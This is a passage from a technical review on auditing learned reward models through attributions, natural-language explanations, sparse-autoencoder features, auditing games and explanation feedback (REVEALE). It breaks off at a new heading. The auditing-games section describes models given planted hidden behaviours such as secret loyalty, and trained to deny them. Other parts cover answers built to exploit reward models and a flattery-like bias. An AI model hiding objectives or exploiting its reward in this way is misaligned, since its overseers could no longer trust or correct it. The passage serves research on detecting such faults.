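In 2022, Tien and colleagues applied the methods of Michaud and colleagues to rewards learned from comparisons, though a program rather than a person made the choices. They ran a trained robot once, mapped the gradient of the reward with respect to each input at every time step, and made a second map of the range over which each input varied during the run.

The second map was essential for the spinning robot because the gradient for the speed of its joints was only slightly positive and would have been easy to overlook, but the speed varied over a very large range. With made-up numbers, a gradient of 0.05 over a range of 200 can change the reward by 10, while a gradient of 1 over a range of 0.5 can change it by only 0.5. However, Tien and colleagues took the range from a robot that was already spinning. Before training an agent, an overseer could instead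 use the physical limits of each input, such as the highest speed the joints can reach.

For the feeding robot, the important evidence was that the learned reward's gradient for the spoon's position relative to the mouth kept the same sign throughout. Under a correct reward, the sign would reverse as the spoon passed the mouth. An overseer could find this problem without training a robot, by moving the spoon from the front of the face to the back in a series of altered inputs and recording the reward at each point.

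Tien and colleagues also tested their suspicion about the reaching robot by removing inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as the joint angles and speeds, and then retraining the reward model and the robot. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed. This is stronger evidence than an attribution map because it shows that the extra inputs caused the bad behaviour and weren't just present in the reward. However, each test requires training a new reward model and a new agent, which takes a lot of computation.

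A feature missing from the reward model's inputs can indirectly affect the attribution maps. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, the maps showed more weight on one joint angle and two parts of the robot's action, none of which should matter. A puzzling weight may therefore mean that the model lacks an input it needs, and deleting the puzzling input would not fix that. In all of these cases, the researchers knew the true reward and had already seen the robot fail, so they knew roughly what to look for in the maps.

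## Auditing the reward models used to train language models

When developers train a chatbot, the reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). People supply the training data by choosing between two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore uses only the difference r(x, A) − r(x, B), and adding any amount b(x) that depends on the prompt alone leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The chatbot can't choose its prompts, so b(x) doesn't affect its behaviour either.

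An overseer should therefore attribute the difference between two answers' scores rather than the score of one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a reward model gives every answer to a certain medical question 6 points, plus 2 if the answer is accurate and 3 if it sounds confident. A confident wrong answer scores 9 and a modest accurate one scores 8. Attributing the 9 gives 6 points to the prompt, 3 to tone and none to accuracy. Attributing the difference of 1 cancels the prompt's 6 points and gives +3 to tone and −2 to accuracy, which shows that the model rewards sounding confident more than being accurate.

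Real answers seldom share enough wording for a word-by-word subtraction. The overseer can instead compare each answer with a blank version of itself, in which neutral tokens replace all the words. If the attribution method is complete, then

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = (total for A's tokens) − (total for B's tokens) + r(x, blank A) − r(x, blank B)

The two blank scores cancel only if they are equal, and they may not be, because the blanks differ in length. If the model rewards length itself, part of the effect could come from the difference between the blank scores, which neither map would show. Checking this takes two extra runs of the model.

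*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) makes a related case for explaining differences in models that generate text. When someone asks why a language model predicted the word "barking", ordinary attributions usually highlight the token just before it. Asking why the model predicted "barking" instead of another word is a more specific question. The calculation is simpler for a language model because it scores both words from a single input, while a reward model needs two inputs to compare two answers.

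### Scores for single tokens

Most recent work on token attribution for reward models uses the attributions to train language models rather than to audit the reward models. A language model in training usually gets its reward at the end of an answer, so hundreds of tokens share one reward. Attributions can divide that reward among the tokens, which may help the model learn faster.

Koo and colleagues computed SHAP and LIME scores for each token, converted them into positive shares that add up to 1, and gave each token its share of the reward during training. On a dataset about helpfulness, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 54.4 per cent of the time with LIME, 54.0 per cent with SHAP, and 48.7 per cent with ordinary training. On another dataset, SHAP did worse than ordinary training (53.8 against 57.6 per cent), and LIME did slightly better (59.2 per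 cent). A combination of the two, using weights chosen by a search program, reached 64.8 per cent.

Shapley values need many runs of the reward model, so other groups have used gradients. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in reward when a neutral "null" token takes its place. They then approximate this for all tokens at once:

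influence of token i ≈ ∇R(eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e_null)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, and ∇R(eᵢ) is the gradient of the reward with respect to that embedding. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the answer's length. Wu and colleagues applied it to process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, averaged 48.0 per cent accuracy on seven benchmarks when only the final answer was rewarded, 50.6 when each step was rewarded, and 53.8 when each step's reward was divided among its tokens according to the attributions.

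In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did something similar without a conventional reward model. They asked a language model whether an answer met a stated criterion, and multiplied the gradient of its verdict's log-probability by each token's embedding. The smallest model they trained scored 3.8 points higher on a set of medical questions with this method than with the strongest method that rewarded only whole answers.

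These results show that token attributions can speed up or improve training, but not that a person could find a flaw in the reward model by reading them. Koo and colleagues prove that their way of dividing the reward among tokens leaves the best policy unchanged. The shares add up to 1, so an answer earns the same total however the method divides it. Attributions that credited the wrong words would also leave the best policy unchanged, though training might take longer to reach it. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that the attributions were right.

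Training can also work better without the signs of the attributions, though an overseer needs them to tell whether a confident tone, for example, raises or lowers the reward. Koo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use the softmax function, which turns attributions of 2, 0 and −2 for three tokens into shares of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A token that lowered the score therefore still receives part of a positive reward. Wu and colleagues use absolute values. When they kept the signs, accuracy fell from 53.8 to 52.6 per cent, possibly because the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance.

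The choice of null token also matters. Wu and colleagues got 53.8 per cent with the padding token, 52.5 with the average of all embeddings, 51.4 with a vector of zeros and 50.3 with the marker that ends a turn in a chat. The last figure is slightly below the 50.6 they got without dividing the reward among tokens. They suggest that this marker signals a finished answer and that the reward model scores answers partly on completeness, so inserting the marker adds information instead of removing it. An overseer faces the same problem with any baseline, but has no accuracy score to check the choice against.

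Koo and colleagues also published an example of their maps, in which almost all versions still placed weight on the final token, probably because the reward model computes its score there. That token carries no content, so a reader would learn little from it. Koo and colleagues add that signals such as a model's attention often do not match what people consider relevant.

An overseer can avoid some of these difficulties because auditing requires far fewer calculations than training. Replacing each token in turn in a 400-token answer takes 401 runs of the reward model, which would be too slow for every answer in training but is feasible for a few hundred answers in an audit. This method also avoids the gradient approximation, which may be poor when the step from a token to the null token is large.

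A harder problem is that many known flaws, such as a preference for long answers, cannot be traced to any single token. In one illustration, an answer tells a user to expect about 70 per cent accuracy, and a padded version repeats this in a longer sentence. Each word in the repetition is appropriate on its own. If the attribution map highlighted the second "70 per cent", a reader could reasonably conclude that the reward depended on the correct figure rather than on length.

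### Dividing the score among parts of the network

One can divide the score among parts of the reward model instead of among words. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents a software library for this. The library relies on how reward models produce a score.

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, processes text in layers. Each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each token. Every component adds its output to a running total. At the last token, the reward model takes a weighted sum of the final total h, with weights w and a constant c:

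r = w · h + c

Because h is a sum, the score splits into a sum as well:

r = w · (embedding) + Σ [w · (attention output) + w · (MLP output)] + c

The score is split into a sum over all layers, and the split is exact apart from a normalisation step before the weights apply. In a model with 32 layers, each of the 64 components gets a signed share of the score.

These shares describe where in the network the score accumulates, but not which words or qualities it depends on. Nadaf examined two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. In both models, the MLP in the last layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the three largest categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness). An overseer couldn't tell from this whether that MLP was adding points for accuracy or for tone.

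Nadaf then tested whether the components with large shares also had large causal effects on the reward. He used activation patching, which runs the network on the preferred answer but replaces one component's output with its output on the rejected answer, and measures how much the reward changes. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's share and the size of this effect.

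| Pair of answers about | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If the shares predicted causal importance, these numbers would be close to 1. But each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the averages cover three pairs per model rather than 695. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair, while computing the shares takes about 10 seconds. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment tests particular examples but considers the overall conclusion robust because it holds in all six cases.

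For the helpfulness pair on Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest shares (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching them had almost no effect on the reward. Patching the first layer's MLP changed it by 30.31. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy in the network, where parallel paths can compensate for a missing late component but nothing later can make up for a missing early one.

I doubt that this is the whole explanation. Only the normalisation and the weighted sum come after the last MLP, so no parallel path can adjust to make up for swapping its output. The last MLP may contribute about the same amount to both answers, in which case swapping its output would change little. The effect of 30.31 is also odd, because the average score gap between the two answers in a helpfulness pair is only 6.4. A swap that moves the score by nearly five times the average gap may be disrupting the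 network's computation instead of transferring what made the rejected answer worse.

The experiment didn't test any word-level maps, so it doesn't show that they are wrong. Replacing a word and running the model again directly measures the causal effect of that replacement. But the experiment does show that an exact split of a score need not predict what happens when one part changes, and the impossibility theorem for complete attributions supports the same caution about input features. An overseer who uses Shapley values or gradients on words can check them by replacing the highest-ranked words and comparing the effects with those of replacing low-ranked words.

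### Statements in words, and how to test them

The claim "this reward model prefers answers that sound confident" is easier for a person to judge than a coloured map of 400 tokens. The overseer can also test the claim by rewriting answers to sound more or less confident and comparing their scores.

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) take a comparison the reward model has already made and rewrite an answer along one high-level attribute at a time, from a fixed list, to see whether the preference reverses. A rewrite that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. Together they indicate which attributes the preference depends on in that comparison, and patterns across many comparisons describe the model more generally. Jiang and colleagues caution that for some comparisons no rewrite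 may reverse the preference. They would also like the process that produces the rewrites to be more closely linked to the reward model.

Language models usually write these rewrites, and they rarely change only what they should. A model told to shorten an answer may also correct its spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a long answer with spelling mistakes scores 5. Its short rewrite loses 1 point for length but gains 2 for corrected spelling, so it scores 6. Comparing it with the original wrongly suggests that length lowers the reward by 1. The model then rewrites the short version as a long one, which keeps the correct spelling and scores 7. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect of length, +1, because the model has corrected the spelling in both.

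The correction works as long as the program makes the same unintended changes both times. For example, if it adds a friendly opening whenever it lengthens a text, double rewriting would count the opening as part of the effect of length. Overseers should therefore read some of the rewrites.

A fixed list of attributes can't contain a flaw that nobody has thought of. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, replace the list with a language model, the explainer, which reads a prompt and two answers and writes down what the reward model may have preferred in the higher-scoring one. One such statement is that the reward model favours explanations broken into ordered steps. Each statement then goes through two tests:

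1. Add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, or strengthen it. The reward should rise.
2. Remove the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer, or weaken it. The reward should fall.

The explainer first learns from statements that GPT-4o wrote. It then produces several sets of statements for each pair, and a program runs two tests on them. Statements that pass both become examples of what to write, and an equal number of failures become examples of what to avoid. Further training on these examples makes the explainer more likely to write statements that pass.

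He and colleagues evaluated the results on 300 new pairs, with three statements for each. The table gives the percentages for the reward model FsfairX. The last column shows how often the statements correctly predicted which answer the reward model had preferred. For the method of Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o picked three attributes from the fixed list for each pair.

| Source of the statements | Adding raises reward | Removing lowers reward | Both | Predicts the preference |
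|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 27 | 28 | 21 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 44 | 36 | 75 |
| Explainer before learning from the tests | 45 | 42 | 32 | 74 |
| Explainer after learning from the tests | 65 | 59 | 48 | 92 |

On two other reward models, the best trained explainers passed both tests 41 per cent of the time for one model and 45 per cent for the other. Some improvement was to be expected because they had been trained using the same tests, though a different language model wrote the rewrites for the evaluation.

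GPT-4o's statements failed at least one test about 64 per cent of the time, and the best explainer's failed about 52 per cent of the time. Many of the statements a language model writes about a reward model are therefore likely to be unsupported, and an overseer who reads them without testing them can easily overlook this, because a false statement can sound as plausible as a true one.

A failed test doesn't prove that a statement is false, however. As with the human and the dog in the driving example, another feature may be enough on its own to keep the reward the same, or the reward may have levelled off. A pass can also mislead, because the rewrite may have changed something else. Each test uses a single rewrite and doesn't apply the correction of Reber and colleagues. Running the same tests on some arbitrary statements would help, because a rewrite with a random effect on the score would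 still move it in the predicted direction about half the time.

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for biases. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished language, repeated details from the prompt and unnecessarily precise statements of uncertainty. To see whether removing these preferences would help, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared, added one of the favored features to the worse answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better one.

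On a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models, accuracy for RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. But training on the same amount of ordinary comparison data raised it to 76.2, so the discovered biases account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. The gains over ordinary data were about 3 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for a Skywork model. This is moderate evidence that the statements described real faults.

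Language models performed nearly all the steps in this pipeline, including the rewriting and much of the work of separating biases from legitimate preferences. That separation depends on what the developers want. For example, RM-Mistral-7B favoured a friendly, validating tone, which could be politeness or an early sign of flattery. Testing can establish that the preference exists, but someone who knows the intended reward has to decide whether it is a fault.

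### Features inside the reward model

Another way to explain a score in words is to look for concepts in the network's internal state, h. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild h from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of h, each feature adds a fixed number of points per unit of activity. A person or a language model then names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

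In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply this when the reward model is unavailable. They start with versions of a language model from before and after reward training. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained version with four from the original, and train a new network to pick out the trained version's answer. That network's score estimates the reward. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual rewards was 0.81 to 0.89.

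A sparse autoencoder then splits the estimated reward into features. To find the faulty ones, Beigi and colleagues look for features that contribute more than two standard deviations above their usual level in answers known to exploit the reward. For a reward biased towards length, they found 22 such features, which fell into groups such as restatement and unnecessary caveats.

The total contribution of these features separated exploitative answers from others fairly well. In the length case, a randomly chosen exploitative answer had a higher total than a randomly chosen normal one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a simple rule based on length. The method needs about 100 to 500 known examples of exploitation, so it can explain a fault that someone has already noticed, but Beigi and colleagues accept that it is less suited to unexpected faults.

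Names for internal features also need testing. Nadaf extracted a direction for each of six concepts from pairs of contrasting answers, and added each direction to Skywork's internal state. All six raised the reward. Agreement had the strongest effect, but this may not mean that Skywork rewards flattery, since confidence and hedging also raised the reward despite being near opposites. When Nadaf instead gave Skywork pairs of actual answers, it scored the confident and flattering versions lower. With only two pairs for each, neither result is firm, but both conflict with the effects of adding the directions. The six directions may share a component, such as general fluency, that their names don't reflect. I would give more weight to the test with actual answers, because a chatbot can affect its reward only through the text it writes.

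### Auditing games

Testing whether an audit works requires a model with a known fault. In an auditing game, some researchers plant an objective or a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game with teams of investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 language models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The behaviours range from obvious to subtle, and the developers also trained the models not to admit to them when asked. An AI agent investigates each model on its own using a set of auditing tools, and researchers can change the set to find out which tools are useful.

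The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, looking for situations where the behaviour appeared. This is more like searching for revealing inputs than attributing a single output.

Both games involve trained language models, not reward models. A language model can answer questions about itself but may also hide what it does, whereas a reward model can't explain anything but will score any text the overseer gives it. Instead of varying prompts, the overseer could vary pairs of answers and look for pairs in which the worse answer gets the higher score. Finding a bad objective in a trained model also doesn't show where it came from, because an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

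The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour had a large effect on how hard it was to find. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. A reward model learns its faults from examples of people's choices, which seem closer to demonstrations than to documents. If the same pattern holds for reward models, success in auditing the document-trained models would overstate how easily an overseer could find a fault that nobody planted.

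## Having a tester approve or reject the explanations

In 2023 Mahmud and colleagues proposed using explanations of a learned reward both to find faults in it and to repair them. In their procedure, REVEALE (reward verification and re-alignment using explanations), a tester approves or rejects the explanations, and a program relearns the reward from the tester's answers.

### The loop

The program starts with pairs of recorded runs and a ranking of each pair. Using the Bradley-Terry formula, it works out how probable each candidate reward is, given these rankings. It then goes through the following steps:

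1. Take the most probable reward.
2. At each test state, show the tester the reward and its attribution to the features. The test states come from the training data, and either the tester picks them or the program draws them at random.
3. If the tester approves, record the attribution as correct.
4. If the tester rejects it, ask for the correct attribution. A tester who can't supply one instead sees the attribution of another candidate reward at the same state and says which of the two is better.
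5. Recompute the probabilities using all the answers, and repeat until one reward passes every test.

The recomputation follows Bayes' rule:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

Here D is the set of ranked runs and C is the tester's feedback. For linear rewards, P(C | R) is zero if R conflicts with any of the feedback, and the same positive number for all other rewards. A reward agrees with a ranking of two explanations if its attribution is more similar to the preferred explanation than to the rejected one. Mahmud and colleagues use cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and equals 1 when the arrows point the same way.

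This example returns to the car whose records show people crossing only with dogs, and assumes that the most probable reward is the one for stopping when both a person and a dog are present. The tester asks for an explanation at such a crossing. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives the first row below as an example of what the program might print. The other rows are invented so that the loop can run to its end.

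| Candidate reward: stop for | Person | Dogs | Person and dogs together | Other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people who have dogs with them | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| people or dogs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| people | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| any object | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The tester sees that dogs count for little unless a person is with them, and rejects the explanation. The program then draws the reward for people or dogs, and the tester prefers its explanation. This eliminates the first reward. The reward for people only survives because it is more similar to the preferred explanation (0.75) than to the rejected one (0.51). The reward for any object survives for the same reason (0.91 against 0.64). If the people-only reward is now the most probable, the tester rejects its explanation because dogs get only 0.05, and a second comparison with the reward for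 people or dogs eliminates that reward. A third comparison eliminates the reward for any object. The tester only had to know that dogs matter by themselves, and the car will now stop for a stray dog even though no record contains one.

This works because the list of features has an entry for the person and the dogs together. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, an earlier workshop version by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), described the states of this task by location, human, dog and bag. A linear reward over those features can't express a rule that requires both the human and the dog, so no attribution could have shown that rule. The researchers did part of the tester's work when they added the combined entry.

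### How much one answer settles

Mahmud and colleagues analyse the loop for linear rewards, R = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. They show that if the rankings of the runs contain no errors, the loop returns only rewards that fit both the rankings and the approved explanations. Several rewards may still fit both, so their other results are about how quickly feedback narrows the choice.

The gradient of a linear reward is its list of weights, so a tester who writes out one correct gradient has specified the entire intended reward. Mahmud and colleagues treat this as the ideal case, but a tester who could do it would hardly need to learn the reward from data.

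The same fact makes approvals risky. Because the program records an approved attribution as exactly correct, a single approved gradient fixes all the weights up to a common scale. A tester who approves a faulty gradient therefore accepts the faulty reward. Tests at other states do little to catch the mistake, because the gradient is the same at every state and only the reward value shown beside it changes.

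With d features, an absolute-value map leaves open up to 2ᵈ combinations of signs, or 32 for five features. The training data rule out some of them, but not necessarily the dangerous ones. Suppose that the intended weights for driving on are −10 for a human, −10 for a dog and +10 for the two together, so that the total is −10 whether one or both are present. The absolute values are 10, 10 and 10. Of the eight sign patterns, three give −10 when both are present, as the records require:

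| Human | Dog | Both together | Reward for driving on, human alone | Reward for driving on, dog alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| −10 | +10 | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| +10 | −10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |

All three produce the same absolute-value map, so even a perfect tester would approve any of them. The second rewards the car for driving on when it meets a stray dog, and the third does so when it meets a person.

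Ranking two explanations is easier than writing one out, and each ranking conveys less. If g₁ and g₂ are the preferred and rejected gradients, scaled to length 1, the ranking tells the program that

w · (g₁ − g₂) > 0

This puts the intended weights on one side of a plane through the origin. If every pair halves the set of weights that are still possible, k pairs leave a share of 1/2ᵏ, and removing x per cent of the set takes

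k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

For 99 per cent this gives 6.64, so seven pairs are enough on average.

Mahmud and colleagues take the halving from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), which derives it for ranked runs under several simplifying assumptions. One is that a new comparison is equally likely to eliminate any wrong reward. In fact, a plane in a random direction separates a wrong reward from the intended one with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors. A comparison therefore eliminates a reward at right angles to the intended one half the time, but almost never eliminates one that is very close to it.

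If all directions are equally likely at the start, the share left after k pairs is the average of (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. With two features this is 1/(k + 1), so seven pairs leave 12.5 per cent of the set instead of the 0.8 per cent given by the halving rule, and removing 99 per cent takes 99 pairs. With five features, seven pairs leave about 3 per cent, and removing 99 per cent takes 11 pairs. The halving rule becomes more accurate as the list of features gets longer, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. For lists short enough for a person to read comfortably, the rule overestimates how much of the set the pairs remove.

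The pairs in the loop come from candidate rewards that already fit the data, so they aren't random, as Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge. The two explanations in a pair may differ very little, or may differ in exactly the respect that the data left open. In the experiments, accuracy on linear rewards peaked at 64 explanations, about nine times the seven that in theory remove 99 per cent of the candidates.

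### When the tester makes mistakes

The analysis assumes that every answer is correct. In the linear version, one wrong ranking gives the intended reward a probability of zero, and later correct answers can't raise it again. If errors are independent, a tester who is right 95 per cent of the time has a 70 per cent chance of getting seven rankings right but less than a 4 per cent chance of getting all 64 right. At 99 per cent accuracy, the chance of getting all 64 right is about 53 per cent.

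Mistakes may do little harm when the two explanations are almost equally good, because the intended weights then lie close to the dividing plane and very similar weights remain on the other side. A systematic mistake is worse because the program would learn it. For example, a tester who believes that a dog matters only when it is with a person would consistently prefer the wrong explanations.

The intended reward must also be among the candidates. If the reward model lacks a necessary input, as when Tien and colleagues left the food out of the inputs to the feeding robot's reward model, a careful tester could reject every explanation and never be shown an acceptable one.

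For neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues replace the strict rule with a penalty. Let D₁ and D₂ be the distances from the network's attribution to the preferred and the rejected explanation. For each ranking, training reduces

−log σ(α(D₂ − D₁))

where σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry formula and α sets how strongly the difference counts. Training adds this to the usual penalty for misranking the recorded runs. A wrong answer then shifts the reward without permanently excluding the right one, which should make the network version more tolerant of mistakes. The results on how many answers are needed don't apply to it.

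### Results in five simulated tasks

Mahmud and colleagues tested the loop in five small tasks whose training data was ambiguous. In Water World, the water was always in the same places during training, so the program could confuse water with location, and the water moved in the tests. Dog Walk is the driving example, and Lava Land is the grid world in which lava never appeared in training. In the navigation task, AVNav, roads with good mobile reception also tended to have bad accident records. In Coin Rush, coins and enemies always had the same colours in training but could have different ones in the tests.

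The rewards were linear in the first three tasks and four-layer neural networks in the other two. The program received 128 recorded runs and 64 ranked pairs of explanations for each linear reward, and 1,024 runs and 256 pairs for each network. Mahmud and colleagues repeated everything 60 times, with a new random seed and dataset each time.

The table shows the average intended reward that agents collected in the test environments. Higher values are better. "Exact" means the program received the correct attribution, and "ranked" means it received only the better of two attributions.

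| Feedback used to learn the reward | Water World | Dog Walk | Lava Land | AVNav | Coin Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.33 | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 | 0.00 |
| Gradient, exact | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.08 | 29.34 |
| Gradient, ranked | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 | 29.11 |
| Absolute value, exact | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.94 | 28.34 |
| Absolute value, ranked | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.51 | 28.57 |
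| LIME, exact | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.29 | 29.34 |
| LIME, ranked | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −5.07 | 29.34 |
| Optimum under the intended reward | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

Signed gradients brought the agents to the optimum, or within 0.01 of it, in all three linear tasks. Ranked feedback worked as well as exact feedback in them. The worst case improved even more in AVNav, from −24.0 without explanations to −4.7 with ranked gradients.

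In Dog Walk, explanations that left out the sign were worse than none. Agents averaged −15.6 with absolute-value maps and −4.19 without explanations, and the worst result with the maps was −23.0. Mahmud and colleagues report that these maps identified dogs as important but not whether their weight should be positive or negative. They don't explain why the agents did worse than with no feedback. A plausible reason is that the data alone left the weight on dogs small or uncertain, while the feedback forced it to be large without fixing its sign. If the weight came out positive, the car would be rewarded for driving past dogs and would tend to do so more often than a car that ignored them.

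With the same maps, agents reached the optimum in Water World, where only the relevant feature was unclear, not the direction of its effect. In Lava Land the maps helped, but agents still fell well short of the optimum. An overseer can't tell beforehand whether the data make the direction clear, so the safe choice is to keep the signs in the maps.

LIME and gradients produce the same attributions for the linear rewards, so they gave the same results there. In AVNav, LIME scored −5.07 with ranked feedback and −4.29 with exact feedback. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this gap to LIME's use of a neighbourhood of states. A ranking only shows that one explanation is better than another, so the preferred one may still be partly wrong, but training moves the network towards it anyway. With LIME, the error can spread to many neighbouring states, while a gradient involves only one. Their account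 is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from a single task. In Coin Rush, LIME with ranked feedback reached the optimum and slightly outperformed gradients.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. With ranked gradient or LIME feedback, agents in Dog Walk still encountered the risk 11 per cent of the time. The penalty for this is supposed to be large, yet they averaged only 0.01 below the optimum. In Coin Rush, ranked gradients averaged 29.11, with a worst case of 17.7 and a standard error of 0.00. If all of these describe the 60 seeds, a single result of 17.7 would by itself produce a standard error of about 0.19. The large differences in the table are probably real, but small ones, such as 29.11 versus 29.34, deserve little weight.

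### Who gave the feedback

Mahmud and colleagues report no study with human testers. They generated the feedback from the intended reward, which they had written themselves. Testing a single method in one of the neural-network tasks took 256 rankings for each of 60 seeds, or 15,360 in total. A person who spent 20 seconds on each ranking would need about 85 hours.

The experiments therefore show that correct feedback on explanations contains enough information to repair these rewards, even when the training data don't. This is useful because more data of the same kind had stopped helping. But the experiments don't show that people can provide such feedback. A simulated tester always picks the explanation closer to the correct one, while a person has to judge from their own idea of what matters. People may agree that a car should stop for dogs and still not know whether a dog's share should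 be 0.15 or 0.40.

The tasks also made the explanations unusually easy to read, since each state consisted of a few named features, such as the number of potholes on a road. *Tell me why* (2024), a paper on training agents with people's preferences and explanations of single steps, objects that REVEALE only works when humans can understand the features. With images, the tester would have to rank two heat maps and decide what each implied about dogs. For a language model's reward, the tester would see scores for hundreds of tokens.

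A single person could still carry out the smaller version of the procedure, since 64 rankings at 20 seconds each take about 21 minutes. Only experiments with people can establish how many of the answers would be right.

### Testing preferences instead of explanations

An overseer can also test a reward without looking at attributions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) use a short set of questions to determine whether a robot's reward leads to the behaviour a person wants, and they compare this method to a driving test. They count a robot as aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's.

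Suppose the person's reward and the robot's reward are both linear in the same known features, and the robot always acts optimally for its own reward. For every state, the tester's program compares an action that is best under the person's reward with one that is not. It calculates the feature totals the robot would accumulate after each action and subtracts the second set of totals from the first. If the robot's weights give every difference a positive value, the robot is aligned. Many of the comparisons are redundant, so the final test can be very short.

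The tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards at single states, its estimates of future reward, or its preferences between runs. In a small island world, the person's reward was 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for water. Two questions comparing runs were enough to verify any robot. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering on land, and the other that it preferred land to water.

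The driving test accepts rewards that a comparison of attributions would reject. A robot with a weight of −60 for water would behave the same way on the island and pass, but its gradient would not exactly match the person's. REVEALE can therefore lead the tester to investigate differences that don't affect behaviour. But it can also repair a reward, whereas the test gives only a pass or a fail.

The two methods also differ in what the tester must think of. The driving test can show whether the car stops for a stray dog only if it includes a question about a run with a stray dog, and a test built from an environment where dogs always accompany people would not include one. An attribution at a familiar crossing might still reveal the fault, if the list of features separates dogs from people with dogs. In theory, value alignment verification can check novel situations, contrary to what Mahmud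 and colleagues say, because Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover an infinite family of environments. But the tester must be able to construct the test environments at will and see the robot's entire policy in each, which is seldom possible in practice.

Brown and colleagues also tried their method with real human preferences. They first had a simulated person with a known reward answer questions in a driving simulator, and a program turned the answers into a test. The best tests, one of which had only six questions, classified rewards with 100 per cent accuracy. When the researchers answered the questions themselves, the best accuracy fell to 72 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, because they had tried to make about half of the rewards aligned.

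The pilot is small and its ground-truth labels are unreliable. The researchers labelled a reward as aligned if the best run under it looked reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches. Some of the fall from 100 to 72 may therefore come from wrong labels rather than inconsistent answers. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that human testers will perform as well as simulated ones, especially since the human testers in this pilot had designed the method.

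The 2024 paper by Mahmud and colleagues restates the REVEALE results and adds no experiment with people. It describes explanation-based assessment as "simple and effective for non-expert users" and suggests that an automated critic could replace the human one. If that critic scores explanations by their similarity to the correct one, someone still has to supply the correct explanation. The paper offers no guarantees for critics who make mistakes and leaves that problem to future work.

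## Whether people shown attributions detect a faulty model

Several research groups have shown people attributions and asked them to judge the model. These studies, which date from 2016 to 2022, used image classifiers, text classifiers and game-playing agents, so none directly tests whether people can detect a wrong reward.

Some of the findings should carry over to reward models, because the maps are calculated the same way and people again have to notice that an output depends on something it shouldn't. But people judging a classifier can also check its predictions. Someone who knows dogs can see that a photograph labelled "pug" shows a beagle, while a reward of 7.3 for a single state isn't obviously right or wrong. The studies also mostly asked people which parts of the input a model used, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone would notice a reward that uses the right feature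 with the wrong sign.

### Favourable results

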